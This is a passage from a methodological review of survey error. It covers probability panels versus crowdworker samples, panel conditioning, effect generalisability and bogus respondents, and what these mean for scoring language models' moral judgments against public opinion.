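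Since June 2025 Pew has also weighted the panel on turnout and vote choice in the 2024 election, using official records to check which members voted. This should remove most of the turnout error, but nonvoters who join a survey panel may still have different views from nonvoters who don't.

Some people have no chance of taking part. Pew interviews only in English and Spanish, so an immigrant who reads only Vietnamese can't answer, and the panel's figures for Asian Americans describe only those who can complete a survey in English or Spanish. The effect on national figures is probably small. If 5% of adults were missing and their acceptance of some act differed by 20 points from everyone else's, the published figure would be off by one point.

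Distrust may be a more serious problem for moral questions. Keeter and colleagues suggest that people who distrust other people or institutions may refuse surveys, which would bias the answers to any question related to trust. Evans and Corichi report that 53% of Americans rate the morality and ethics of their fellow citizens as bad. If the most distrustful people refused to take part, the true figure could well be higher.

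### Repeated surveys, embarrassment and wording

Answering repeated surveys may change what panel members think or report, an effect called panel conditioning. People who joined the American Trends Panel in 2014 and were still active in October 2020 had taken 58 surveys on average.

Amaya and colleagues tested for conditioning with a randomised experiment. After a survey about news in November 2019, Pew stopped asking 1,000 randomly chosen members about news and media for 11 months, and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys on the subject. In August 2020 both groups answered some of the original questions again. In the smaller group, 57% said they followed government and public affairs most of the time, compared with 50% in the larger group. New recruits also reported discussing politics more often than established members did.

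Amaya and colleagues think the experienced members had become more honest. People like to present themselves as good citizens, a tendency survey researchers call social desirability bias, and they may do so less once they trust the organisation asking. Amaya and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness or haste could produce the same pattern. Repeated surveying did not seem to change members' party or how often they voted, but it may have led a few to register.

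This is fairly reassuring, although Pew was testing its own panel and chose questions about news and politics rather than moral judgments. Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, argue that social scientists should worry more about conditioning than they do. Pew's members take fewer than two surveys a month on varied subjects, so they have less practice than crowdworkers who do studies every day.

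Social desirability can also affect moral answers directly. Ninety per cent of respondents told Pew that it is wrong for married people to have an affair, and some of them may have given the respectable answer instead of their own view. Pew limits this pressure by having most people answer on a screen, and only 145 of the 3,605 respondents spoke to an interviewer. A model does not face the same social pressure, but it may have learned from public writing in which people also gave respectable answers. Agreement between the model and the survey would then be weak evidence of what people privately believe.

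Question order and wording also add error. Pew asks about moral issues in random order, which spreads any influence of one item on the next evenly across the sample. A researcher should also shuffle the items for the model. In May 2025 Pew asked one random half of its respondents about "homosexuality" and the other half about "homosexual behavior". In the first group, 39% answered "morally wrong", compared with 41% in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

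The answer options can matter more than the wording. Evans and Corichi list three results for drinking alcohol:

- In 2017, 31% called it morally acceptable, 13% morally wrong and 55% not a moral issue.
- In 2022, the figures were 21%, 16% and 62%.
- In 2025, they were 29%, 16% and 55%.

Many Americans seem to have no firm preference between calling alcohol "acceptable" and "not a moral issue", and other questions in the same survey may have nudged them toward either answer. Disapproval of alcohol probably didn't rise and then fall. A model that exactly reproduced the 2017 answers would miss the 2022 share for "acceptable" by ten points, but by only three if the researcher combined the two permissive answers.

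### Small groups

Chance error grows quickly when a researcher compares a model with one part of the public. The March 2025 survey included 219 Black Protestants (margin of error 7.1 points) and 324 white non-evangelical Protestants (5.5 points). In the first group, 47% said abortion was wrong, compared with 39% in the second. The margin for the difference between them is $\sqrt{7.1^2+5.5^2}$, or about nine points, so the eight-point gap doesn't establish that the groups disagree, let alone which of them a model resembles more.

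The number of respondents can make a group's results look more precise than they are. Pew interviewed 359 Jewish adults, and a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 5.2 points. The actual margin was 8.0 points, because the weights count some of these people much more than others. A simple random sample of about 150 people would estimate a percentage just as precisely.

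This can distort comparisons between groups in studies such as OpinionQA, which scored models against 60 groups. Even a model whose answers matched every group's true opinions perfectly would score higher against some groups than others. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a sample with a margin of error of 1.9 points is off by about 0.8 points on average, so the model would score about 0.99 against all adults. With a margin of 8.0 points, the average error is about 3.3 points, and the model would score about 0.97 against Jewish adults. It would seem to represent Jewish adults less well only because Pew had interviewed fewer of them. Averaging over many questions wouldn't remove this difference, because a distance score counts errors in either direction as disagreement.

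### What election errors imply for opinions

Many polls in 2020 overstated Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump, which raised the question of whether their figures on other subjects were wrong too. Keeter and colleagues tested this by weighting the same data in two ways. They used 48 questions on subjects such as immigration, race, health care and trust in government, taken from nine surveys of the American Trends Panel.

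One version had Biden ahead by his true margin of 4.4 points among voters, with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats among nonvoters. The other had him ahead by 12 points, the largest lead in any major news organisation's national poll during the last two weeks of the campaign, and gave Democrats a 10-point advantage among nonvoters. Both versions matched the population on the usual demographic traits.

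Across 198 answer options, the average change was less than one percentage point and the largest was three. The main reason is arithmetic. A lead changes by two points whenever one voter in a hundred switches sides, so correcting a 12-point lead to 4.4 means replacing only 3.8% of voters. And supporters of the two candidates don't disagree completely about issues. If a share $s$ of the sample changes from Biden voters to Trump voters, an opinion moves by

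$$\Delta = s\,(a_T-a_B),$$

where $a_T$ and $a_B$ are the shares of Trump and Biden voters who hold it. A smaller government appealed to 81% of Trump voters and 23% of Biden voters, so the figure for voters should move by 0.038 × 58, or about 2.2 points. In the full test, which also changed the mix of nonvoters, this answer moved by 2 points.

The same calculation works for the moral questions in the 2025 surveys. Counting independents who lean towards a party, 71% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats said abortion was morally wrong. An error in the party mix as large as the one Keeter and colleagues simulated would move the national figure by about two points. The same error would move the figure for gambling, which 33% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats consider wrong, by less than half a point.

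An error in an election poll causes a much smaller error in opinion estimates, provided that the poll's only problem was having too few of one candidate's supporters. Keeter and colleagues had to assume that the Trump voters in their panel held the same views as Trump voters elsewhere. If the panel attracted unusually trusting or moderate Trump voters, adding more of them would not correct its results. The test is good evidence that an error in the party mix alone has little effect on opinion estimates, but it can't measure the panel's total error on moral or political opinions.

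Pew Research Center's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* reports a similar result for more recent data. When Pew added the 2024 vote to its weighting, 182 of 184 estimates moved by one point or less, and the other two moved by two points. Pew had already weighted these surveys on party, so there was less left to correct.

### The smallest gap that counts

Let $m$ be the model's percentage for some answer, $h$ the panel's and $t$ the true figure for the population. If the panel is off by at most $e$ points, then

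$$|m-h|-e\;\le\;|m-t|\;\le\;|m-h|+e.$$

If 47% of a panel calls abortion wrong and that figure may be off by up to three points, the true figure lies between 44% and 50%. A model that calls abortion wrong in 49% of runs could then be exactly right or as much as five points too high, and further testing against the same panel wouldn't show which. A researcher shouldn't count the two-point gap as a fault in the model or prefer another model merely because it gives 47%.

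To use this rule, she needs an estimate of $e$. She can estimate the part that comes from chance by comparing two random halves of one panel. Each half has fewer people than the whole, so the typical gap between the halves is about twice the chance error of the full sample. In Pew's May 2025 survey, the margin of error was 1.4 points for the full sample and 2.0 points for each half, so the margin for the difference between halves was 2.8 points. This comparison can't detect the panel's biases, because both halves share them.

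Repeating a question also reveals some other sources of error, such as the influence of other items in the questionnaire. Pew asked about the morality of homosexuality in March 2025 and again, in the same words, six weeks later. The share who answered "morally wrong" was 39% both times, but "acceptable" rose from 20% to 23% and "not a moral issue" fell from 40% to 37%. A model that matched the March figures exactly would have differed from the May figures by three points on two of the three options.

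Comparing two separately recruited panels is a tougher test, because their organisers use different letters, payments and rules for removing members. A researcher could do it in four steps:

1. Put the same moral questions to both panels in the same weeks, and weight both in the same way.
2. Score one panel against the other with the formula used for the model. Suppose the result is 0.96.
3. Score the model against each panel. If it also reaches 0.96, it is as close to either panel as they are to each other, and a higher score is no evidence of a closer match with the public.
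4. Compare models with each other on both panels. If two models change places when the panel changes, the data can't rank them.

Organisations can already do this. For a survey in May 2026, Pew Research Center combined 10,091 members of its own panel with 2,483 from three others. A fair comparison, though, would need a cross-section of adults from each panel rather than, say, extra members of one religious group.

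Two panels can still agree and both be wrong. The three panels in the 2021 test differed from one another by about a point on turnout, but all of them were at least eight points too high. The gap between panels is therefore a minimum for $e$, and the 2.6-point average error on factual questions is a second guide. For a contested moral question put to all US adults, it seems sensible to ignore gaps of up to about three points, and somewhat larger ones if the subject involves trust or civic duty. This allowance is too small to matter for the largest gaps, such as the 41 points between GPT-6-sol and the Korean public, but small differences between leading models could fall within it.

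### Is "gold standard" an outdated label?

Critics think even this is too generous to probability panels. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) cites Michael Bailey's book *Polling at a Crossroads* (2024), which argues that changes in society have made random sampling increasingly hard to carry out properly. Enns and Marshall, who work for the survey company Verasight, note that telephone surveys in the 1990s had response rates of 36%, while the most rigorous probability surveys now reach about 1.6% to 3.4%. They consider it very unlikely that the two or three people in a hundred who answer resemble the rest.

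They also report that a probability survey one of them ran in October 2020 put Biden 20.8 points ahead, more than 16 points above his actual margin. All 81 probability polls in their data from the end of that campaign overstated his share of the vote. A higher response rate does not guarantee accuracy. The 2020 American National Election Studies had a response rate of 36.7%, but Tyler and colleagues found that Trump supporters were less likely to respond. Researchers have used that survey as the standard for judging opinions in nine opt-in samples, so this finding matters for the evidence on those samples too.

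Despite these errors, probability samples have usually done better in accuracy tests. Enns and Marshall object that the opt-in samples in Pew's 2021 test used simple quotas, and that two of them came through marketplaces. This is a fair objection to judging every opt-in sample by that test, but it is weak here because many moral benchmarks use crowdworkers without any quotas. They also call the older accuracy tests outdated, partly because telephone surveys still had much higher response rates in 2012. Yet the online probability panel that beat all six opt-in samples in the 2012 test had a response rate of only 2%, as they mention in a note.

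Recent elections don't settle whether probability polls are more accurate than opt-in polls. In 2024, according to Enns and Marshall, probability polls were 0.9 points more accurate. But among organisations that had joined a transparency scheme or archived their data, opt-in polls were one point more accurate.

The two sides disagree about the label, but both would judge a survey by more than how it recruited people. Enns and Marshall accept that many probability surveys are accurate, and Pew Research Center says that some recent ones were far off because of poor weighting. Probability panels' better record on factual questions is still a good reason to prefer them for moral questions, but it doesn't show that their percentages are exact.

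A survey that badly misses an election result can still be useful for scoring models. Correcting Biden's margin in the October 2020 poll would have required replacing about 8% of its voters. If the party mix had been the poll's only fault, and the partisan gap on abortion had been as wide as in 2025, the poll would have understated the share of people who consider abortion wrong by about four points.

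## Whether effects found with crowdworkers hold in representative samples

A sample can misrepresent how many people hold a view and still give a good estimate of an effect, such as how much a broken promise lowers acceptance of an act. Much research on Mechanical Turk and Prolific relies on this, because the researchers want to know what changes people's judgments, not how common each judgment is. Defenders of opt-in samples often limit their claims to estimating effects. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2021), in *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, recommend such samples for experiments but call their use for descriptive work "generally inadvisable".

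### The argument from uniform effects

The usual defence of crowdworker experiments has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An experiment assigns people at random to one version or the other, so both groups contain the same mix of people, apart from chance.
2. An unusual mix therefore distorts the effect only if some kinds of people react more strongly than others.
3. Such differences are usually small.
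4. So an effect found with crowdworkers will be about the same in the population.

The first premise holds as long as researchers keep everyone they assigned. In a 2013 experiment, Press, Sagan and Valentino gave people different news articles about a US military strike, then dropped those who failed questions about what they had read. If one article is harder to follow than another, more of its readers will fail and be dropped, and the remaining groups may no longer be alike. Aronow, Baron and Pinson pointed out this problem in 2019 and obtained different estimates when they kept everyone.

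When an effect differs between groups, its average size depends on how much of the sample each group makes up. Suppose people judge a doctor who ends a dying patient's life, and one version of the case adds that the patient asked for it. This detail raises acceptance by 20 points among less religious people and by 5 points among more religious people. If less religious people make up 80% of a crowdworker pool, the average effect there is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points, compared with 12.5 points in an evenly split population.

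For any two groups, the error is

$$\tau_S-\tau_P=(s-p)(\tau_1-\tau_2),$$

where $\tau_S$ and $\tau_P$ are the effects in the sample and the population, $s$ and $p$ are the first group's shares of each, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the effects within the two groups. In the example this gives 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points. The error is large only if the sample's make-up is far off and the groups also react very differently. In the 2019 comparison described earlier, 39% of Mechanical Turk workers but only 13% of the national sample called themselves atheist or agnostic. If the doctor's case moved atheists and agnostics by 20 points and everyone else by 5, those workers would overstate the effect by 0.26 × 15, or about 4 points. The same workers would overstate the level of acceptance by much more if atheists and agnostics were, say, 50 points more accepting than other people (0.26 × 50 = 13 points).

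The share of people who already accept an act limits how much an effect can raise it, because a percentage can't go above 100. If 95% of crowdworkers already accept an act, a good reason for it can raise their acceptance by five points at most, while the same reason might raise acceptance from 60% to 80% among US adults. Crowdworkers whose initial acceptance is unrepresentative can therefore show an unrepresentative effect, even if they are as open to persuasion as everyone else. Researchers should be wary of effects measured on items where crowdworkers are nearly unanimous.

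### Repeating national experiments on Mechanical Turk

Much of the evidence on the third premise comes from Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a US programme that runs researchers' experiments on a national probability panel. Other researchers can repeat the experiments with crowdworkers and compare the effects.

In 2015, *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, by Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues, compared the effects found in 20 experiments on Mechanical Turk with those found in national samples. The correlation was 0.75. Coppock took 12 experiments that other researchers had run on probability samples, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and the death penalty, and repeated them on Mechanical Turk. Across the 40 effects he could compare, the correlation was 0.85. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original samples, 18 were also significant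 among the crowdworkers, all in the same direction as in the original.

Coppock also repeated three of the experiments on new national probability samples. The crowdworkers' effects correlated at 0.96 with the new national results, while the old national results correlated at 0.85 with the new ones. These figures come from only ten effects, so the difference between them may be due to chance. But they suggest that the year an experiment is run can matter at least as much as the kind of sample it uses.

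These correlations show that effects that are larger among crowdworkers also tend to be larger among the public, but not whether the effects are the same size in both groups. Peyton and colleagues report that the median effect in Coppock's project was 66% as large on Mechanical Turk as in the original study. Journals tend to favour striking results, so first estimates are often too high, and some of this shrinkage might have appeared in any replication.

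In *The Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates Across Samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) asked why average effects among crowdworkers and the public agreed so well. One possibility was that nearly everyone reacts alike. Another was that people react very differently, but in ways unrelated to whether they join Mechanical Turk. The team combined 27 pairs of experiments from the two earlier projects, with 101,745 survey responses, and calculated each effect separately for 16 groups, such as women, Republicans and people aged 60 or over.

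For each group, the team then fitted a line relating the national effects to the crowdworker effects. A slope of 1 would mean that effects were the same size in both samples, and a slope of 0.8 would mean that an effect of 10 among crowdworkers tended to go with an effect of 8 in the national sample. The slopes ranged from 0.71 for liberals to 1.01 for moderates. The 95% confidence interval excluded 1 only for conservatives, though several of the intervals were very wide. Most of these slopes suggest slightly larger effects among crowdworkers, whereas Coppock's median suggested smaller ones, so no fixed factor converts crowdworker effects into national ones.

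A group's effect in the national sample differed significantly from its effect in the crowdworker sample in 59 of 393 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20, so some of the differences are probably real. The two samples did not show significant effects in opposite directions in any of the 59.

Within a single experiment, the groups that reacted most strongly in the national sample were usually different from those that did so on Mechanical Turk. Coppock and colleagues attribute this to the groups' effects all being close to the overall average, which made their ranking largely noise. They conclude that the two kinds of sample agreed mainly because reactions were nearly uniform. This is good evidence for the third premise, at least for experiments that try to change people's opinions on policy.

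The evidence is weaker for small differences, which experiments of ordinary size can easily miss. With 1,000 people per version in each sample and answers split about evenly, the margin of error for the difference between the two samples' effects is about six points, so the 4.5-point error in the doctor example would usually go unnoticed. Coppock and colleagues expected that larger samples would reveal differences, but argued that differences which need such large samples can't be very big. They also compared people only by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race, and not by religion, which may matter more than any of these for euthanasia or blasphemy.

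*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024) supports the third premise with a wider range of studies. It uses 70 projects in which several laboratories ran the same study on different groups. Effects tended to vary little between the groups and much more with the design of the experiment and the method of analysis, though the number of studies was limited and the estimates were very uncertain. If the pattern is right, a researcher who compares a model with people should take at least as much care to use the same wording and scoring for both as to choose where the people come from.

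### When the pool changes the effect

The replication projects didn't choose their experiments with this argument in mind, and most of those experiments affected people in similar ways. In 2014, Krupnikov and Levine instead used treatments that they expected to affect some groups more than others, and the correlation between effects on Mechanical Turk and in a YouGov sample was only 0.41. The low correlation shows that the close match in other studies depends on the kind of experiment. It doesn't show which sample was closer to the public, because YouGov's panel is also opt-in.

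*Exposing Omitted Moderators* (Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson, 2023) challenges the third premise most directly. It reports five studies with more than 11,000 people from ten online panels and one student laboratory. The panels included Mechanical Turk, Prolific and several used mainly for market research, and everyone within a study received the same questionnaire. In the first study, 6,438 people did five well-known tasks, including one that measured how strongly people stick with a preselected option and another that measured how much the framing of a choice changes their decision.

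Their analysis separates levels from effects. In slightly simplified notation, person $i$'s answer is

$$y_i=\beta+\delta T_i+\sum_p\gamma_p d_{pi}+\sum_p\epsilon_p T_i d_{pi},$$

where $T_i$ is 1 for people who saw the changed version and 0 for the others, and $d_{pi}$ is 1 if the person belongs to panel $p$. The term $\gamma_p$ captures how far a panel's answers are higher or lower from the start, and $\epsilon_p$ captures how far its reaction to the change is stronger or weaker. If effects were uniform, every $\epsilon_p$ would be zero, apart from chance. Instead, the effects differed substantially between panels, especially for preselected options and framing.

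Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues trace these differences to four traits: skill at reasoning through new problems, attention to the task, general knowledge and vocabulary, and experience with the same task. People who have done the task before may show smaller effects. Quotas do not usually cover any of these traits, although age and education are related to some of them. Two Prolific samples could therefore both match the census on age, sex and ethnicity and still respond differently to the same scenario.

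This result is compatible with the 27 pairs of experiments. Many of those experiments tested attempts to persuade people about a policy, and the comparison was between one crowdwork site and national samples. The tasks in the newer studies depend more on how carefully people read and calculate, which varies a good deal between panels. Moral scenarios probably fall between the two, because a reader has to notice that the patient asked to die but doesn't have to do any arithmetic.

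The newer studies compare convenience pools with one another, so they can't show how far each pool is from the public. But if two pools give clearly different effects, at least one of them must differ from the population. A researcher who uses only one pool can't tell whether its effect matches the population's.

*Testing the Waters* (Snowberg and Yariv, 2021) compared students, Mechanical Turk workers and a representative US sample on a range of economic choices. Different behaviours were related to each other in much the same way in all three samples, which is encouraging for research on how judgments relate to each other. But the Mechanical Turk workers and the representative sample gave noisier answers than the students, so random selection did not reduce noise.

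Noise matters because researchers often divide an effect by the spread of people's answers so they can compare effects measured on different scales. A half-point difference on a seven-point scale is a third of a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 1.5, but only a quarter if it is 2. A model might then appear to react more strongly than people only because people's answers were more scattered. The noisier sample would also need nearly 80% more people to measure the difference as precisely.

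A crowdworker pool can also change over time. Aksoy, Chadd and colleagues (2021) found that, in many economic tasks, Mechanical Turk workers during the COVID-19 pandemic behaved differently from workers before it, even after accounting for changes in their demographics. Coppock's replications date from 2015, so they are weaker evidence about workers recruited five years later.

### Smaller effects in 2020

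Peyton and colleagues tested how well earlier results held up in 2020. Between March and July they recruited 13 quota samples of about 1,000 Americans each through Lucid, a marketplace for survey respondents, and repeated 12 published experiments a total of 33 times. They judged that ten of the 12 experiments replicated, one partly replicated and one failed to replicate.

The effects were usually smaller than before. Those that went in the expected direction averaged 73% of their earlier size. The average was much higher for one task, in which people chose between pairs of imaginary immigrants who differed in education, language, job and other traits. The 2020 effects for this task averaged 87% of those found in a nationally representative sample in 2012. In the other experiments, the average was 48%, according to the corrected figures in *Errata for Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022)*.

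Inattentive respondents could explain much of the shrinkage. Someone who clicks through without reading can't react to a change in the text, so if a share $a$ of the sample pays attention, the measured effect is $a$ times the effect among attentive people. With 73% attentive, a 20-point effect would appear as 14.6 points. Other researchers had found attention falling on Lucid during the same months, which supports this explanation, but only two of the project's surveys included attention checks.

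Recruitment may not be the main cause of the differences, because most of the compared surveys also differ in year and in how they questioned people. For example, Americans support more spending on "assistance for the poor" than on "welfare". This effect was about one standard deviation in the General Social Survey, a government-funded national survey conducted in person, but only 0.44 in web surveys of volunteers. The volunteers may react less strongly to the word "welfare", or people may answer differently when an interviewer is present. The one effect that failed to replicate is also hard to attribute to recruitment. In a 1998 national telephone survey, telling people how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid raised support for it. The 2020 sample showed no such rise, but the 22 years between the surveys could also explain the difference.

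### Moral judgments

Few of these experiments are about right and wrong. The side-effect effect, which the philosopher Joshua Knobe described in 2003, is the closest to ordinary moral judgment. A company chairman starts a programme to make money and says he doesn't care what it does to the environment. The programme harms the environment in one version of the story and helps it in the other. Among people Knobe recruited in a New York park, 82% said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment in the first version, but only 23% said he intentionally helped it in the second.

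Peyton and colleagues repeated this experiment and two others that involve life and death. In one, the nuclear-strike study, people read about an attack on a terrorist weapons laboratory in Syria. In the other, a disease threatens 600 lives, and people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, with the results described either as lives saved or as deaths. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

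| Judgment and change | Earlier results | Lucid quota samples, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman acted intentionally: harm rather than help | 59 (people in a park, 2003); 64 (online sample, 2018) | 39 |
| Prefers a nuclear strike: conventional weapons have a 45% rather than a 90% chance of success | 48 (YouGov, 2013); 51 (Mechanical Turk, 2019) | 13 |
| Strike was ethical: nuclear rather than conventional | −6 (YouGov, 2013); −13 (Mechanical Turk, 2019) | −4 |
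| Chooses the certain outcome: lives saved rather than deaths | 29 (five earlier studies combined) | 15 |

The side-effect effect was large and in the same direction in all three samples, so a researcher can reasonably expect it in a random sample of US adults. Its size varied, however, which makes a claim that a model shows the effect "as strongly as people do" much less secure. A model with a 39-point difference would match one human sample and fall 25 points short of another.

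The effect on preference for a nuclear strike was almost the same size among YouGov panel members and Mechanical Turk workers, although the two pools recruit in different ways. It was about a quarter as large in the Lucid sample. The earlier YouGov and Mechanical Turk studies had offered a chance to win $100 for answering questions about the article correctly, but Lucid did not allow such bonuses. How carefully people read may therefore have mattered more than which pool they came from. The results on whether the strike was ethical are less informative because only the Mechanical Turk effect was clearly different from zero.

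Some moral effects appeared in several kinds of volunteers. But none of the samples for these four judgments was a national probability sample, so the results don't show whether crowdworkers react as strongly as the public.

The same test would be useful for trolley cases, which appear in many studies of models. In the "switch" case, a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the "footbridge" case, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. People are typically far more willing to accept diverting the trolley than pushing the man. The 27 pairs of national and crowdworker experiments are mostly about social and political attitudes, so they are only indirect evidence about this difference. A researcher could randomly assign members of a probability panel to one case or the other, do the same with crowdworkers in the same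 weeks, and compare how much acceptance drops from the switch case to the footbridge case in each sample.

People may react less uniformly to moral scenarios than to policy arguments. A new fact about trade may move most people a little, but learning that a patient asked to die may be decisive for someone who values personal choice and irrelevant to someone who believes that only God may end a life. This is a conjecture, but it matters here because crowdworker samples tend to lack people with that religious belief.

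Researchers can check for such differences within their own crowdworker sample, but they need a large one. Suppose that 1,000 crowdworkers judge the doctor, half of them in each version, and that 200 are more religious. If answers split about evenly, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups' effects is over 15 points. A true difference of 15 points would therefore fail to reach significance about half the time, so a non-significant result wouldn't show that the effect is the same in both groups.

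### Matching an effect and matching a level

A model can match an effect without matching the level of acceptance, and vice versa. Suppose that 50% of US adults accept the doctor's act in the first version and 62.5% accept it when the patient asked for it. A model that goes from 80% to 92.5% reproduces the 12.5-point effect exactly but is 30 points too permissive in both versions. A model that gives 56% in both versions stays within 6.5 points of the public but shows no effect of the patient's request. Researchers therefore need to report both comparisons.

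Effects are hard to interpret when a model gives the same answer in nearly every run. If the model accepts the act in 99% of runs in both versions, the effect is zero, but if the added detail changes its answer, the effect may be close to 100 points. Neither resembles a 12.5-point shift in a divided public. One remedy is to average over many scenarios, so that the result depends on how often the detail changes the model's answer. This differs slightly from the human effect, which depends on how many people change their minds about each scenario.

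Predicting how people will react is a separate skill from reacting as they do. The best-known early test of prediction is a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 experiments on representative US samples. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, called it the largest such test up to then and reported that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the effects, after adjusting for measurement error. If that figure is really a correlation of 0.91, GPT-4 predicted 83% of the variation, which is still high.

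The national samples make this study better evidence about Americans' reactions than a test against crowdworkers would be. But a high figure of this kind mainly shows that GPT-4 could tell large effects from small ones, not that it estimated their sizes accurately. Nor does the figure show that GPT-4's own moral judgments would change in the same way.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer work has tested both skills, though not on the same scale. Sauter and Schirmer compared effects in models' own judgments with effects in people, but their small volunteer sample, like a crowdworker sample, leaves it uncertain whether the effects in people hold for other kinds of people. The test of Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on European populations examined differences between groups rather than reactions to a changed scenario.

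## Careless and fraudulent respondents

People who take surveys for money can often collect it without reading the questions. Pew Research Center calls those who make no effort to answer truthfully "bogus respondents". Bad answers can arise in several ways:

- Inattention: a person means to answer properly but misses a detail, such as the fact that a dying patient asked to die.
- Random answering: a person clicks on options without reading them.
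- Habitual "Yes" answering: a person says "Yes" to whatever the survey asks, perhaps because a "Yes" often qualifies people for more surveys.
- False identity: a person lies about her age, ethnicity or country to get into a survey. She may then answer the moral questions sincerely, but she belongs to the wrong population.
- Simple scripted bots: a program fills in the form with fixed or random choices. (Answers written by language models are a separate problem.)

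Some people also give outrageous answers for fun.

### How bogus answers change a percentage

Let $t$ be the percentage of genuine respondents who hold a view, $b$ the share of the sample that is bogus, and $g$ the percentage of bogus respondents who give the matching answer. The survey will then report

$$o=(1-b)\,t+b\,g.$$

In Pew's 2021 accuracy test, 8% of opt-in respondents said "Yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon experiences, compared with 1% to 2% of respondents in the probability panels. If 8% of a sample says "Yes" to everything, a view that 5% of the other respondents hold will appear to be held by 12.6% of the sample (0.92 × 5 + 8). If 1% to 2% of the sample does so, the figure will be about 6% to 7%.

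Bogus respondents may claim to be young or Hispanic because researchers are keen to recruit these groups. They may also claim to be Hispanic because surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity with a yes-or-no question. In the opt-in samples, 15% of supposed 18- to 29-year-olds and 19% of supposed Hispanic adults said "Yes" at least ten times. If all of them also said "Yes" to a view held by 5% of the other respondents, that view would appear at about 19% in the first group and 23% in the second.

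Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* describes a December 2023 poll by *The Economist* and YouGov in which one in five young Americans agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same statement to young Americans in a more rigorous poll, 3% agreed. YouGov's chief scientist, Doug Rivers, later said that his company had relaxed its quality standards for people under 30 and should have excluded about half of them. If half the group was bogus and the other half agreed at Pew's rate of 3%, 37% of the bogus half would have had to agree to bring the total to 20%.

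### What bogus answers do to agreement scores

The next table shows what happens to three yes-or-no items if a fifth of the sample is bogus.

| Genuine respondents who say the act is acceptable | If the rest answer at random | If the rest always say "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 95% | 86% | 96% |

Random answering pulls the results for every item towards the middle, so a model that matches the genuine respondents looks too extreme. On the first item, a model that answers "acceptable" in 5% of runs would have a distance score of 0.91 instead of 1. A model that answers "acceptable" in 20% of runs would score 0.94 and seem better, because it is only 6 points from the reported figure, even though it is 15 points from the genuine respondents.

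When many people answer each item, random answering doesn't change the correlation between the model's figures and the item averages, because it applies the same linear change to every percentage, and a linear change of this kind doesn't affect a correlation. When few people answer each item, random answers also add noise, which lowers the correlation.

Habitual "Yes" answering also leaves the correlation unchanged, provided that "Yes" always means "acceptable". If some items ask whether an act is acceptable and others ask whether it is wrong, habitual "Yes" answers raise measured acceptance on the first kind and lower it on the second. With 8% habitual "Yes" answerers, an act that 5% of genuine respondents accept will seem acceptable to 12.6% under the first wording and 4.6% under the second. Using each wording for half the sample gives an average of 8.6%, the same as random answering would.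 Balanced wording therefore reduces the error on rare views but does not remove it.

Keeping only the labels that annotators agree on gives a benchmark some protection against careless respondents. Suppose 95% of genuine annotators agree about an item, but a fifth of all annotators answer at random. Under the four-out-of-five rule used for much of ETHICS, the item would get the wrong label only about twice in a thousand times. The main harm is that the rule would discard the item about 15% of the time, compared with 2% if nobody answered at random. Qualification tests, such as the one for the ETHICS workers, also keep out many people who don't read the questions.

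### Pew's test of three screening methods

In August 2026 Pew Research Center published a test of ways to remove bogus respondents. It had surveyed 11,114 US adults in November 2024, shortly after the presidential election. Pew recruited them without quotas from Lucid, the marketplace Peyton and colleagues had used for their experiments in 2020.

Pew's first method was to ask trap questions to which the true answer is almost certainly "No". It asked whether people used Fizzypress, an invented social network, and whether they had received money in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920. It also asked whether they had visited the International Space Station or served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever built. Between 6% and 10% said "Yes" to each question, and 18% said "Yes" to at least one.

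The second method was Sentry, a prescreening system from CloudResearch. It asks a few questions before the survey and checks each person's device, browser and location. Sentry normally turns away anyone who fails, but Pew let everyone continue so that it could compare the results with and without those who failed. Nearly half the sample failed at least one check, most often because of a poor written answer.

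For the third method, Pew asked people for their name and address and looked them up in a commercial file of registered voters. About half agreed to give these details, and Pew found a match for 73% of those people. This left only 36% of the original sample.

Pew couldn't know which respondents were bogus, so it looked for signs of careless answering. One sign was the order effect. Pew showed half the sample the answer options in one order and half in the reverse order, which should make little difference to people who read them all. On one question, 43% said undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when that option came first, compared with 34% when it came second. The table gives the average order effect over 13 questions, along with the other main results. Pew weighted each version of the sample separately.

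| Screening method | People left | Said "Yes" to 10 or more of 15 questions | Average order effect | Presidential vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,114 | 7% | 7 points | Tie |
| Trap questions | 9,151 | 1% | 3 points | Harris +3 |
| Prescreening | 5,745 | 2% | 4 points | Harris +6 |
| Voter-file matching | 3,977 | 12% | 9 points | Harris +7 |

Trap questions and prescreening both improved the data considerably. Trap questions also reduced the share of irrelevant, meaningless or apparently machine-written answers to an open question from 12% to 7%, and prescreening reduced it to 5%. Prescreening removed nearly three times as many people as the trap questions but did no better on order effects or "Yes" answering, so many of the people it removed were probably answering well enough.

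Voter-file matching made the data worse because it removed mostly genuine people. Among those who refused to give their name and address, 3% habitually answered "Yes", compared with 12% of those who agreed. The refusers' order effect on the immigration question was just 2 points. Some bogus respondents gave a name and address that matched the file, possibly someone else's.

### Two errors that cancelled out

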